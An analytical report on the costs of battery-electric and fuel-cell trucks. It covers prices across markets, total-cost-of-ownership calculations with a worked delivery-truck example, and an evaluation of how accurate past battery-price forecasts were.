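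Transport Topics' *Study Finds US Class 8 Battery-Electric Truck Prices Rising* reports a median 2025 price of $411,200 for electric trucks, compared with $172,500 for diesel. Xie and colleagues' bottom-up estimates for that year were $233,000 for a short-haul electric tractor and $410,000 for a long-haul one. The reported median includes both types, and only 36% of the electric vehicle records list battery capacity, so bigger batteries may explain part of the rise in prices.

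Battery prices and integration costs probably don't explain all of the $238,700 American premium over diesel. Even at $207 per kWh and an integration factor of 1.5, the 504 kWh battery of the truck in the worked example accounts for only about $139,000 of it in 2022 dollars. The other $100,000 or so has to come from a larger battery, other parts or higher margins.

The comparison with Europe also suggests that battery size alone does not explain US prices. *Zero Emission Class 8 Tractor Pricing Comparisons* (2024), from California's air regulator, CARB, gives an average price of $435,839 in the United States and about $342,000 for European trucks of similar capability. Busch and colleagues report that the gap was still nearly $57,000 after a further adjustment for performance. They suspect weak competition and secret prices, and warn that subsidies can raise what buyers are willing to pay.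 CARB found no sign that its own sales mandate had caused the gap, but it has an interest in that conclusion.

Manufacturers blame raw materials, warranties and supply chains for rising U.S. electric truck prices, according to FleetOwner's *Why are U.S. EV truck costs rising while Europe’s fall?*. One fleet representative said that start-ups dominated the early market and that prices rose when established firms with loyal customers entered it. European makers may also be holding prices down to sell enough electric trucks to meet CO2 limits. Nobody has tested these explanations properly.

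FleetOwner also reports a 2026 analysis of European trucks by the consultancy ERM, in which assembly, overheads, investment and profit came to £85,992 for an electric truck and £42,900 for a diesel one. In both cases that is about a third of the price, so the truck sells for 1.4 to 1.5 times the cost of its components. DOE's factor of 1.2 for most heavier vehicles looks low by comparison. If manufacturers added only £42,900 to the component cost of the electric truck, as they do for the diesel one, it would cost about £43,000 less.

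Smaller vehicles have followed the forecasts better. By 2025, American electric trucks in Class 4, a light delivery class, cost 40% less than in 2020. But the median price of the larger Class 6 trucks rose by more than 20% between the 2025 and 2026 model years, and electric city buses cost 13% more in 2025 than in 2020.

China is the clearest exception to high prices for heavy trucks. The median electric tractor there cost $119,600 in the 2024 model year, compared with $379,800 in the United States, according to CCJ's *Heavy BEV pricing in the U.S. out of sync*. The Chinese price was below that of an American diesel and below every 2040 price for an electric tractor in the studies above. The Chinese truck may be simpler and have a smaller battery, and the Chinese sample is small. Still, a projection that never goes below $120,000 implies that other countries won't match the prices Chinese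 factories already achieve.

That price is also below the $144,000 that Burke and colleagues projected for a short-haul fuel-cell tractor in 2030. Their Class 7 truck gives a closer comparison. At 2026 battery prices, the battery-electric version costs about $139,000 in China and $186,000 elsewhere. At DOE's current low-volume fuel-cell cost, about $350 per kW in 2026 dollars, the fuel-cell version costs about $203,000. On present evidence, the fuel-cell truck is therefore unlikely to be cheaper for city deliveries in 2030, and the case for it is stronger in long-haul work.

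Even after a large fall in price, electric trucks may still cost American buyers more than diesels. CCJ's *Battery electric catching diesel in TCO, report says* describes a forecast by the North American Council for Freight Efficiency that electric truck prices will drop by 45% by 2035. A drop of that size from the 2025 median would bring the price to about $226,000, still $54,000 more than the diesel. Anyone projecting American prices for 2040 should therefore start from what buyers pay now, and explain how much of the excess over the built-up price will disappear and why.

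## Calculating the total cost of ownership

The total cost of ownership (TCO), which adds running costs to the purchase price and subtracts the resale value, can reverse a comparison based on purchase price alone, because an electric truck often costs more to buy than a diesel but less to run. The cost per mile is

[P + Σ (E + M) × D / (1 + r)ⁿ⁻¹ − R / (1 + r)ᴺ⁻¹] / total miles

where P is the purchase price, E and M are the energy and maintenance costs per mile, D is the distance driven in year n, r is the discount rate and R is the resale value after N years. The sum covers every year from 1 to N.

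Burke and colleagues use this method in their truck study, but their printed formulas contain several errors. They add the resale value instead of subtracting it, multiply the diesel price by miles per gallon instead of dividing by it, and in places discount yearly costs with 1 − r instead of 1 + r. The published results are consistent with the correct formulas.

### One delivery truck, three powertrains

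The worked example is the study's Class 3 delivery truck, which weighs about 7 tonnes and is bought in 2030. It covers 20,000 miles a year for five years, and the discount rate is 10%. The electric versions have a range of 150 miles. Energy use includes an extra 15% for hills and traffic.

| | Diesel | Battery-electric | Fuel-cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy price | $3.75 per gallon | $0.17 per kWh | $7 per kg |
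| Energy use per mile | 0.091 gallons | 0.867 kWh | 0.042 kg |
| Energy cost per mile | $0.34 | $0.15 | $0.30 |
| Maintenance per mile | $0.20 | $0.16 | $0.17 |
| Purchase price | $57,000 | $61,315 | $58,953 |
| Energy and maintenance, discounted | $44,998 | $25,637 | $38,859 |
| Resale value, discounted | −$19,466 | −$15,748 | −$20,133 |
| Total | $82,532 | $71,204 | $77,679 |
| Cost per mile | $0.83 | $0.71 | $0.78 |
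| Published cost per mile | $0.83 | $0.73 | $0.77 |

The small differences from the published figures may come from the study's assumption that trucks drive 2–3% less each year.

Resale value is one of the weaker inputs. In the study, the diesel and fuel-cell trucks keep half their value after five years. The battery truck keeps half the value of everything except the battery, which keeps only 15%. That seems low for a battery with a projected life of at least 10 years. If the whole battery truck kept half its value, it would cost 66 cents a mile.

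Costs per mile from different studies are often not comparable. The formula above divides discounted dollars by undiscounted miles. *Assessing total cost of driving competitiveness of zero-emission trucks* (Ledna, Muratori and colleagues, 2024) instead spreads the purchase price over the years with a capital recovery factor, which in effect discounts the miles too. Using that method here would raise the diesel truck's cost to 99 cents per mile and the battery truck's to 85 cents, so the battery truck would still be cheaper.

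### Distance, discount rate and years of ownership

In the worked example, the diesel truck is cheapest below about 4,200 miles a year and the battery truck is cheapest above about 10,200. The fuel-cell truck is cheapest in between, but only because the study assumes a fuel-cell system cost of $118 per kW. At DOE's estimate of $155 per kW for large factories, the fuel-cell truck isn't the cheapest at any annual mileage.

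Long distances favour battery trucks only if there is somewhere to charge them. In *Cost competitiveness of alternative heavy-duty truck technologies under real-world utilisation profiles*, Hoppe, Ueckerdt and colleagues (2026) used survey data on four million European trucks to estimate how far each truck drives in a year and on its longest day. In their medium scenario for 2030, a truck with a small battery costs less to own than a diesel for 91% of all kilometres driven, and one with a large battery for 69%. These shares fall to 21% and 25% after they exclude trucks that could not complete their longest day with the available range and charging. By 2035, with more chargers and better trucks, the shares rise to 63% and 77%.

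Those results also depend on European policy. Without carbon pricing, fuel mandates and lower road tolls for electric trucks, the large-battery truck would be cheaper for less than 10% of kilometres in 2030.

The discount rate matters most when a truck has a large price premium. Burke and colleagues' 300-mile long-haul battery truck costs $78,000 more than a diesel in 2030 and saves about $19,300 a year. Over five years, those savings are worth $91,000 at a 3% discount rate, $80,400 at 10% and $74,300 at 15%. If both trucks have the same resale value, the battery truck is cheaper at 10% but not at 15%.

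Burke and colleagues use a 10% discount rate for a five-year owner and 3% for a 15-year calculation that represents society's costs. Changing the rate and the period together makes it hard to tell which one matters. A longer period usually favors the truck with lower running costs, and Muratori, Borlaug and colleagues warn in *Road to zero* (2023) that counting only the first few years can undervalue electric trucks. But a first owner who plans to sell after five years benefits from later savings only if they raise the truck's resale price.

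### Battery size and life

Over 15 years, the published costs for the delivery truck are 73 cents a mile for diesel, 66 for battery-electric and 67 for fuel-cell. The inputs in the table reproduce the diesel and fuel-cell figures to within a cent, but give only 55 cents for the battery truck. The 11-cent difference adds up to about $22,000 over the truck's life, almost exactly the price of its battery, so the published figure probably includes a replacement battery.

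By the study's own rule, this truck shouldn't need a replacement battery. The rule assumes that a battery lasts for 1,500 deep discharges, or about 250,000 miles in this truck, which covers only about 210,000 miles in 15 years. But a short-haul tractor driven 45,000 miles a year would wear out its 504 kWh battery after about 288,000 miles, in less than six and a half years. The study prices a replacement at the cost of the original battery, which is too high if batteries keep getting cheaper.

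An oversized battery also raises the cost per mile. ICCT's *Real-World Use Cases for Zero-Emission Trucks* (2025) found that the European trucks it analysed used only 44% of their battery capacity on average, because fleets had sized the batteries for their most demanding day. The delivery truck in the example averages 80 miles a day over 250 working days a year, which uses about 38% of its battery. The 100-mile version would cost 65 cents a mile instead of 71, provided the fleet could give its longest routes to other trucks.

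### Home, depot or public charging

The battery delivery truck is cheaper than the diesel truck if electricity costs less than 33 cents per kWh, and cheaper than the fuel-cell truck if electricity costs less than 26 cents. Ledna and colleagues estimate that charging in 2025 cost 21 cents at a depot and 36 cents at a public station on a main route, including the equipment. A fleet that charges at its depot therefore saves money with this truck, while one that depends on public stations could lose money. These costs are modelled, and actual station prices may differ.

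For a battery-electric car, the energy saving comes mainly from charging at home. A car that uses 0.29 kWh per mile and travels 12,000 miles a year costs about $590 to charge at home at 17 cents per kWh, but $1,250 away from home at 36 cents. A petrol car that gets 35 miles per gallon would cost $1,200 to fuel at $3.50 a gallon. A driver without home charging may therefore save nothing on energy, and would have only lower maintenance costs to offset a higher purchase price.

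Burke and colleagues assume that electricity costs 17 cents per kWh from 2020 to 2040. Two cents of that pay for a $100,000 charger that delivers 4.5 million kWh over 15 years, which requires running it at full power for more than eight hours every day. At a quarter of that use, the charger would add 9 cents per kWh. The 17 cents excludes demand charges, which utilities base on a customer's peak power use, and the cost of upgrading the local grid. Burke and colleagues argue that fleets can limit demand charges by charging at night, and that California lets utilities spread some upgrade costs across all customers.

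Argonne National Laboratory found that if drivers are paid by the hour while a truck charges, labour can become the largest part of its ownership cost. Ledna and colleagues value charging time on the road at $75 an hour, so an hour of charging on a 500-mile day adds 15 cents a mile. They estimate that a 500-mile battery truck spends between 10 minutes and two hours charging per shift. Hoppe and colleagues add no labour cost for charging, because European drivers must already take a 45-minute break after four and a half hours of driving. This helps explain why their long-haul results favour batteries more.

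### Infrastructure cost per vehicle

The cost of building chargers and hydrogen stations can look small when divided among a large fleet. Burke, Zhao and Fulton (2024) estimate that by 2040 public fast charging could cost $2,000 per battery-electric car and hydrogen refuelling $1,100 per fuel-cell car. The U.S. Department of Energy gives a similar range of $640 to $1,600 in station capital per fuel-cell car, in 2016 dollars. Over 180,000 miles, $2,000 is about a cent a mile.

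California's fuel-cell fleet has stayed small, which raises the cost of hydrogen stations per car. The California Energy Commission had invested $174 million in stations for cars by September 2025, when the state had about 14,100 fuel-cell cars. That is roughly $12,300 of public money per car. The working stations could serve more than twice as many cars, but the network was available only about 60% of the time.

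An analyst should add infrastructure costs separately only if the energy price excludes them. A retail hydrogen price usually covers at least part of the station's cost, but a household electricity tariff doesn't cover the cost of a home charger.

### The UC Davis results to 2040

Burke and colleagues assume that hydrogen falls from $12 per kg in 2020 to $8.50 in 2025, about $7 in 2030 and $5 in 2040. Diesel rises from $3.25 to $4 a gallon. None of these prices includes fuel taxes. The resulting five-year ownership costs, in dollars per mile, are:

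| | Diesel 2030 | BEV 2030 | FCEV 2030 | Diesel 2040 | BEV 2040 | FCEV 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 3 delivery truck | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Short-haul tractor | 0.95 | 1.01 | 1.18 | 0.85–0.89 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Long-haul tractor, 500 miles | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| City bus | 2.86 | 2.46 | 2.62 | 2.84 | 2.29 | 2.32 |

The two 2040 figures for the diesel short-haul tractor come from different tables in the study.

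The long-haul fuel-cell truck's cost advantage in 2040 depends on hydrogen reaching $5 per kg. In the study's sensitivity tests, each extra dollar per kg adds about 7 cents a mile to this truck's cost. At that rate, it would lose its advantage over the battery truck at about $6 per kg and over diesel at less than $7.

The study concludes that in 2030 fuel-cell trucks will need hydrogen at about $7 to $7.50 per kg to compete with diesel. The break-even price varies by truck. For the delivery truck in the worked example, it is $8.40 against diesel but $5.20 against the battery-electric version.

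The projections for cars are similar. Burke, Zhao and Fulton expect both battery-electric and fuel-cell cars to have five-year ownership costs close to or slightly below those of petrol cars by 2040.

Payback time, a simpler measure, is the extra purchase price divided by the yearly savings on energy and maintenance. It ignores resale value and discounting. For battery trucks bought in 2025, the study gives payback times of about 5 to 12 years. For those bought in 2030, most payback times fall to three years or less, but long-haul trucks take four to six. Fuel-cell trucks bought in 2025 never pay back their extra price, because they cost more to run than diesels. Of those bought in 2030, the smallest pay back in under five years and the larger delivery trucks in 10 to 12, but long-haul trucks still never do.

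The payback figures probably understate the benefit of fuel cells in delivery work. For the Class 3 truck, the calculation seems to raise hydrogen use by 15% to account for hills and traffic, but not diesel use. Raising both shortens the fuel-cell truck's payback period from 3.1 years to about 1.3.

### Fuel prices so far

Hydrogen for cars costs far more than in any of these projections. Pump prices in California averaged $33.49 per kg in 2024, according to S&P Global, and had more than doubled since September 2021. CARB (2025) still described "persistently high pump prices" in December 2025 and explained that high prices discourage driving, which leaves stations with fewer sales to cover their fixed costs. At $33.49 per kg, DOE's midsize fuel-cell car would cost about 54 cents a mile to fuel, or $6,400 a year, compared with $590 a year for the battery-electric car above with home charging.

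Truck and bus operators pay less for hydrogen because they buy larger volumes, usually under fixed contracts. In July 2024, S&P Global reported prices of $7 to $15 per kg, including an offer of $8.75 for Californian buses. Hoppe and colleagues cite a recent American estimate of $15.25 for hydrogen delivered to trucks. At that price, the fuel-cell delivery truck would cost $1.07 a mile, 24 cents more than the diesel truck. The cheapest contracts were already near the price UC Davis considers competitive, but a projection starting from $8.50 in 2025 is optimistic for most truck operators.

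Diesel prices can also change the result. In early March 2026, American diesel rose by 39.6 cents a gallon within days, after drone attacks on a Saudi refinery and a halt to gas production in Qatar, according to the Center for Jobs and the Economy's *California Energy Price Data for February 2026* (2026). If such a rise lasted five years, it would add 3 cents a mile to the cost of the diesel delivery truck. Diesel would have to fall to $2.25 a gallon for the diesel truck to match the battery truck's cost, and to $3.11 to match the fuel-cell truck's.

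### NREL's case for parity by 2035

Ledna and colleagues, most of them at NREL, find that by 2035 at least one kind of electric truck could match diesel in every part of the American truck market, without subsidies. They count three to five years of costs at a 7% discount rate, and leave out differences in resale value. Their central case uses these prices:

| | 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
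| Depot charging, $ per kWh | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Public charging on main routes, $ per kWh | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Hydrogen, $ per kg | 9 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Diesel, $ per gallon | 3.99 | 3.65 | 3.74 | 3.92 |
| Battery, $ per kWh | 217 | 139 | 80 | 50 |
| Fuel cell, $ per kW | 175 | 129 | 80 | 60 |

The finding is strongest for small and medium trucks on short routes. In 2035, battery versions would have a lower total cost of ownership than diesel ones at average charging prices of up to 35 to 40 cents per kWh, so they would be cheaper even at the public price in the table.

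Long-haul trucks have a much narrower cost margin. A 500-mile battery truck needs an average charging price of 17 or 18 cents per kWh, or 22 cents if it can charge twice as fast, at 1 MW, because faster charging saves the driver's time. With public charging at 26 cents, the truck would have to do much of its charging at a depot, which is difficult on long trips.

In the central case, fuel-cell trucks are the first to reach cost parity with diesel on the longest routes, in 2034. That requires hydrogen at $5 per kg or less, and the $4 assumed for 2035 comes from DOE targets that would require large investments and incentives. If hydrogen stays more expensive, these routes would depend on battery trucks, which don't reach parity there until 2045. The projection of parity in all segments by 2035 therefore depends largely on the price of hydrogen, and the evidence for it is much weaker than the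 evidence for parity in local delivery.

### Argonne's two scenarios to 2050

Argonne's newer study, *Total cost of ownership of vehicle electrification and fuel switching options* (2025), gives a more cautious timeline. It covers a small SUV, a medium delivery truck, a port truck, a long-haul truck and a city bus from 2021 to 2050, under scenarios of slow and fast technical progress. Modern petrol and diesel vehicles generally cost less to own now. By 2050, the battery-electric SUV with a 300-mile range is the cheapest SUV to own, particularly with fast progress. In the fast scenario, battery-electric and fuel-cell trucks and buses could both cost less to own than diesel ones by 2050.

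NREL's central case also assumes fast progress for electric trucks and slow progress for diesels. If electric trucks progress slowly instead, their share of sales in 2035 falls from 94% to 23%. Both laboratories' favourable results for trucks therefore depend on components improving quickly.

Batteries have come much closer than hydrogen to the prices assumed in an earlier forecast of cost parity. Argonne National Laboratory (2021) expected fuel-cell cars to reach parity by 2030 with hydrogen at $5 per kg, and battery-electric cars by 2035 with batteries at $98 per usable kWh, or about $90 per kWh of total capacity if drivers can use 92% of a pack. The average vehicle pack, at $104 per kWh in 2026, is already close to that price, nine years early. Hydrogen for cars in California cost more than six times the $5 per kg target in 2024.

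## How past battery cost forecasts performed

Battery prices have often fallen to forecast levels years earlier than predicted. Forecasters were too pessimistic, but comparing their forecasts with the wrong prices has made the errors look larger than they were.

### Scoring a forecast

A simple way to score a forecast is to divide the forecast cost by the actual cost. A score of 1.25 means the forecast was 25% too high, and 0.80 means it was 20% too low. A ratio works better than a difference in dollars because an error of $30 per kWh is minor when packs cost $1,000 per kWh but serious when they cost $100. Averaging the logarithms of several scores is better than averaging the scores themselves. Scores of 2 and 0.5 are equally wrong in opposite directions, but their ordinary average is 1.25, which wrongly suggests that the forecasts were too high overall.

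A forecast price and the actual price should be compared in the same year's dollars. In December 2019, BloombergNEF's *Battery Pack Prices Fall As Market Ramps Up* predicted that the average pack would fall below $100 per kWh in 2024. The 2024 survey found an average of $115, or about $94 in 2019 dollars, so the prediction was right if BloombergNEF made it in constant dollars, as it normally does.

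A forecast should also be compared with actual prices for the same product in the same market. In Burke and colleagues' base case, truck makers pay $175 per kWh for batteries in 2025. If that is in 2020 dollars, it equals roughly $220 in today's dollars, which is about 6% above 2026 prices outside China and about twice 2026 prices in China. Without the inflation adjustment, the forecast would look too low outside China.

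Company targets should be left out of the test, because a missed target shows that the company fell short rather than that a forecaster misjudged the market. Targets can also be misreported. In September 2020 Tesla announced a goal of cutting battery costs by 56% before 2025. APC UK's *Cost Floor Li ion Sources 2021* (2021) converts this into a pack cost of $73 per kWh, apparently starting from $129. That is a 43% cut, whereas a 56% cut would give $57.

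### Nykvist and Nilsson's review

Nykvist and Nilsson (2015) made the best-known early check on battery forecasts in *Rapidly falling costs of battery packs for electric vehicles*. They collected 85 cost estimates from journals, consultancies, news reports and carmakers, and based their results on the 53 that were not repeats. Using a regression, they estimated that the industry's average cost fell by about 14% a year, from more than $1,000 per kWh in 2007 to about $410 in 2014. The carmakers that sold the most electric cars already paid about $300 per kWh, and their costs were falling by 8% a year.

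Those figures were two to four times lower than those in many recent journal papers, and probably already below the average projection for 2020. They were also very uncertain, with 95% ranges of $250 to $670 for the industry and $140 to $620 for the market leaders. But a Tesla engineer's remark about the Model S implied about $310, which gave the $300 estimate some outside support.

Nykvist and Nilsson then forecast that the two groups' costs would meet at about $230 in 2017 or 2018 if sales kept doubling every year. This was far below most academic forecasts at the time, but still too high. BloombergNEF's average for 2018 was $176, or about $166 in 2014 dollars, and packs for electric cars probably cost less than that average.

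They thought the market leaders' 8% annual decline was more likely to last than the industry's 14%, which they believed partly reflected the correction of earlier overestimates. Extended to 2025, a fall of 8% a year from $300 gives $120, and a fall of 14% a year from $410 gives $78. The average pack for a battery-electric car cost $99 that year, or about $73 in 2014 dollars. The 14% rate was much closer, although their reason for doubting it was sensible.

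Their learning rates did worse. They estimated that costs fell by 6% to 9% with each doubling of cumulative production, compared with the 20% that Ziegler and Trancik later found for cells. Even after eight doublings, a 256-fold increase, those rates would have brought costs down only to $183–193. The cost data were too noisy to use directly, so the researchers fitted the curve to their own smoothed averages, which is the only reason the fit looked nearly perfect.

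The choice of production figures probably lowered the learning rates too. Nykvist and Nilsson counted only vehicle batteries, whose cumulative capacity started near zero and was more than doubling every year. The cells in those batteries had already benefited from two decades of production for laptops and phones. Including that earlier production would have given fewer doublings, and so a larger fall in cost for each one.

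### The record from 2012 to 2026

The most optimistic forecast that Nykvist and Nilsson found outside academia came from McKinsey, which concluded in 2012 that packs could reach $200 per kWh by 2020 and $160 by 2025. BloombergNEF was also cautious. In about 2016, when packs cost around $300, it forecast $120 by 2030, according to Utility Dive. That equals roughly $165 in 2026 dollars, and the average price has been below that since 2023.

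BloombergNEF then became much more optimistic. Its 2019 release forecast about $100/kWh by 2023, and in *Battery Pack Prices Cited Below $100/kWh for the First Time in 2020* (2020) it forecast $101/kWh for 2023. It expected that even a return to the high material prices of 2018 would delay reaching $100/kWh by only two years.

BloombergNEF's *Lithium-ion Battery Pack Prices Rise for First Time* (2022) reported that pack prices had risen 7% in real terms, to $151/kWh, and attributed the increase to inflation and the rising cost of raw materials and components. LFP pack prices rose 27% because they are particularly exposed to the price of lithium carbonate. BloombergNEF expected pack prices to be $152/kWh in 2023 and to fall below $100/kWh by 2026, two years later than it had previously forecast.

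The rise in battery pack prices lasted only a year. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Hit Record Low of $139/kWh* (2023) forecast $133/kWh for 2024 and $113/kWh for 2025, but prices again fell faster than forecast, reaching $115/kWh in 2024. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices See Largest Drop Since 2017* (2024) then forecast a fall of just $3/kWh in 2025.

The table gives each outcome in the same year's dollars as the forecast, converted using the yearly changes BloombergNEF announced where possible and US consumer prices otherwise. Where a source doesn't state a dollar year, the conversion assumes a year close to publication.

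| Forecast | For | Forecast, $ per kWh | Outcome, $ per kWh | Forecast ÷ outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, 2012 | 2020 | 200 | 112 | 1.79 |
| McKinsey, 2012 | 2025 | 160 | 71 | 2.25 |
| Nykvist and Nilsson, 2015 | 2018 | 230 | 166 | 1.39 |
| Hsieh and colleagues, 2019 (NMC only) | 2025 | 143 | 98 | 1.46 |
| BloombergNEF, 2019 | 2023 | 100 | 117 | 0.85 |
| BloombergNEF, 2020 | 2023 | 101 | 118 | 0.86 |
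| Car forecast used by Burke and colleagues, 2022 | 2025 | 100 | 80 | 1.25 |
| BloombergNEF, 2022 | 2023 | 152 | 130 | 1.17 |
| BloombergNEF, 2022 | 2026 | just under 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| BloombergNEF, 2023 | 2024 | 133 | 111 | 1.20 |
| BloombergNEF, 2023 | 2025 | 113 | 102 | 1.11 |
| BloombergNEF, 2024 | 2025 | 112 | 106 | 1.06 |
| BloombergNEF, 2025 | 2026 | 105 | 114 | 0.92 |

The McKinsey and Burke rows use BloombergNEF's average for battery-electric vehicle packs. The Nykvist and Nilsson row and all the BloombergNEF rows use its average for all packs.

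The four forecasts that other organisations made before 2020 were all at least 39% too high. BloombergNEF's forecasts since 2019 show almost no bias, with an average score of 1.01 and a typical error of about 12% in either direction. BloombergNEF has the advantage of forecasting the results of its own survey, whose methods it knows better than anyone.

Its one-year-ahead forecasts have been surprisingly weak. The four in the table, made from 2022 to 2025, missed by an average of 13%, compared with 14% for assuming each time that the price would not change. An analyst with a good long-term method therefore has little reason to adjust the first year of a projection towards the latest short-term forecast.

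The accuracy of Burke and colleagues' car forecast again depends on which market it is compared with. The forecast was 25% above the world average price for electric-car packs, but only about 3% above the North American average for all packs. Their source expected a price of $75 by 2030, or roughly $95 in 2026 dollars. The average electric-car pack is now only about 8% above that price, while North American packs would have to get about a third cheaper to reach it.

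Modest errors in battery prices can cause large errors in the estimated cost of a policy, because that cost is normally the difference between two much larger totals. In the worked example, an electric car costs $6,300 more than a petrol one today, and a 10% cheaper battery would cut that gap by $1,200, or 19%. UC Davis lowered its estimate of the cost of California's transition to zero-emission vehicles from $25 billion to $14 billion, and then to $7 billion, a total fall of 72%. Batteries would need to be only about 38% cheaper to shrink the gap in the worked example by the same proportion, though other assumptions behind the UC Davis estimate probably changed as well.

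### The missed forecast for 2026

BloombergNEF's December 2025 forecast of $105 for 2026, which EVXL reported, was 8% too low.

BloombergNEF expected raw material prices to push battery prices up, but thought the spread of cheap LFP batteries would outweigh this. By early 2026, lithium cost more than twice as much as a year before. The IEA attributes this to unexpectedly fast growth in demand, especially for stationary storage, along with low Chinese stocks and supply disruptions such as the suspension of a CATL mine. Demand for storage also made LFP cells scarce, so they pushed the average battery price up rather than down.

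Government taxes and tariffs added to the forecast errors. According to 陆, China's new consumption tax on lithium-ion batteries started at 2% in September 2026 and will rise to 4% a year later. A battery cost model can't predict taxes, but an analyst can show how a tax of a given size would affect costs.

This affected electric cars less. Applying the expected 3% fall to electric-car packs would have given about $99 in 2026 dollars, 5% below the actual $104. The rise probably won't last. Stoikou told Kothari that prices peaked in early 2026 and were definitely falling by the end of the year. The rise is also poor evidence that prices are approaching a floor that only new technology could break, because 2026 was a year of shortages and new taxes. EVXL had suggested such a floor after a slow decline was forecast for 2026.

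### "Are we too pessimistic?"

The broadest recent test covers stationary batteries rather than vehicle packs. *Are we too pessimistic?* (Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 150 scenarios from 40 studies with observed costs. It uses studies published since 2020 that included long-term energy scenarios, and adjusts their cost projections up to 2050 for inflation. The sample covers solar panels and wind turbines as well as lithium-ion systems that can deliver full power for four hours.

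Average projections of battery costs ranged from $125 to $180 per kWh for 2030, and most of those for 2050 ranged from $75 to $115. Battery systems already cost around $100 per kWh when the study appeared, which was below most projections for 2030 and within the range for 2050.

In their comparison, Vatankhah Ghadim and colleagues give the dollar year as 2023 in one place and 2021 in another. They say their series of actual battery costs covers whole systems, but they cite BloombergNEF's 2023 survey of pack prices for it. Comparing projections for complete systems with pack prices would make the projections look more pessimistic than they were.

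The price of a complete system is a better comparison, and it supports the same conclusion. Energy-Storage.news' *Battery storage system prices continue to fall sharply* (2025) gives BloombergNEF's 2025 average as $117, already below the bottom of the range projected for 2030.

The conclusion is weaker for the United States. *Are we too pessimistic?* found that NREL's projection was unusually high partly because it included permitting, land and other costs that most studies left out. The laboratory, now called NLR, still projects high costs in *Cost Projections for Utility-Scale Battery Storage* (2025). Its low, middle and high cases for 2035 are $152, $247 and $349 per kWh, all above the world average for 2025. But according to 陆, Chinese storage systems cost only about a third as much as American ones in 2025, down from about half in 2023. Comparing an American projection with a world average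 that includes cheap Chinese systems would therefore make the projection look more pessimistic than it is.

### Why forecasts were usually too high

Old data explain much of the bias. Nykvist and Nilsson traced a cost of $1,000 per kWh published in 2012 to figures from 2007 and 2008. If prices fall by 14% a year, a five-year-old price is more than twice the current one, and the error carries through every later year of the projection. The IEA's storage projection in *Are we too pessimistic?* has the same problem, because it applied a reasonable learning rate of 16% to battery costs from 2015.

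Researchers who need a battery cost but don't specialise in batteries often use figures that are too high. *Global LCOEs of decentralized off-grid renewable energy systems* (2022) reviewed 100 studies of off-grid power and found that their battery costs tended to be higher than those observed in the market. Eleven of the studies gave no cost figures. Recent contract prices can help correct projections. *A multi-model framework for identifying affordable low-carbon electricity pathways for India* (2026) found such a large gap between published projections and auction results that it adjusted its projections to match the auctions. It also used an older American projection instead of a newer one, because the newer one showed costs rising in 2024, when costs in India had not risen.

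Forecasters also underestimated demand. Under Wright's law, a forecast that assumes too little production will predict prices that are too high. In 2019 BloombergNEF expected cumulative demand to pass 2 TWh in 2024. Its later figures for annual demand add up to about 2.7 TWh for 2022 to 2024 alone, and cumulative production had probably reached about 4 TWh by then. At a 20% learning rate, one unexpected doubling of cumulative production would make a price forecast 25% too high. Yet BloombergNEF's price forecast for 2024 was about right, so prices must have fallen less with each doubling than it had assumed. The spike in metal prices is a likely reason.

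Higher demand lowers battery prices in the long run, but over a year or two it raises them. BloombergNEF attributed the 2023 price fall partly to weaker demand than the industry had expected, and slower growth in electric car sales contributed to the 20% drop in 2024. In 2026, demand for storage was unexpectedly strong and prices rose. Factories take years to build, so an unexpected change in demand first affects how hard suppliers compete, and only later affects the experience and scale that lower costs. An analyst who raises a demand forecast should therefore lower the price forecast for 2040, but not the one for next year.

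Competition also means that some cost forecasts were more accurate than they look. In 2024 cell prices fell by more than metal prices, which Stoikou took as a sign that manufacturers' margins were shrinking. A study that correctly predicted the cost of making a battery would have looked too high when compared with the price.

The switch to LFP is a popular explanation for why past forecasts were too high. Saur Energy's *For BESS cynics how global agencies failed to predict the BESS boom* argues that forecasters in 2020 concentrated on NMC and didn't foresee China's manufacturing growth. ("BESS" means battery energy storage systems.) LFP has clearly lowered average prices in recent years. If every pack in 2025 had cost the NMC average of $128/kWh, the overall average would have been 19% higher. But in 2023 LFP packs averaged $130/kWh, only 6% below the average for all packs, so the switch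 can't explain much of the earlier pessimism. Some forecasters also took LFP into account. BloombergNEF's 2020 release described it as a competitive alternative with the lowest reported cell price, and its forecast for 2023 turned out too low.

Some forecasters were cautious. Nykvist and Nilsson preferred the slower of their two trends, and Hsieh and colleagues, at MIT, expected packs to cost $124 per kWh in 2030. *Powering The EV Revolution* (2019) reports that McKerracher of BloombergNEF objected at the time that the average had already reached $176 per kWh the year before. This objection didn't address the MIT argument about metal costs, but it was a useful warning that the forecast would hold only if the long decline in costs slowed sharply.

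### Learning curves against expert judgement

Meng and colleagues compared cost forecasts for six energy technologies and found that statistical models performed better than experts, though both tended to overestimate costs. Elena Verdolini, one of the researchers, says the central forecasts for 2019 were too high for five of the six technologies, according to *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs*, a summary from CORDIS, the European Union's research information service.

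Forecasts that use learning curves can still be too pessimistic. Only a handful of the studies that Vatankhah Ghadim and colleagues examined explained their forecasting method, and almost all of those used learning curves. Nykvist and Nilsson's learning rates also implied prices more than twice the actual ones. A learning curve works well only if the starting price is current, the price history is long and the production figures include all the production that contributed to learning.

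BloombergNEF used both approaches in its 2022 release. Its forecast for 2023 relied on a view of the lithium market and was 17% too high. Its forecast for 2026 relied on the learning rate it had observed and put the price just under $100 in 2022 dollars. The actual average fell to about $96 in 2025 and returned to about $100 in 2026. This is only one accurate forecast, and different metal prices could have made it wrong. But the results fit the broader pattern that trends over several years are easier to predict than the market over the next year.

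### Whether to expect the same bias to 2040

If a forecaster is consistently too pessimistic, each new forecast for the same year should be lower than the last. BloombergNEF's forecasts for 2030 followed this pattern until about 2020:

| Forecast made | Price in 2030, as published | Approximate price in 2026 dollars | Yearly fall needed from $117 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2016 | $120 | $165 | none |
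| 2019 | $61 | $79 | 9% |
| 2020 | $58 | $74 | 11% |
| 2023 | $80 | $87 | 7% |

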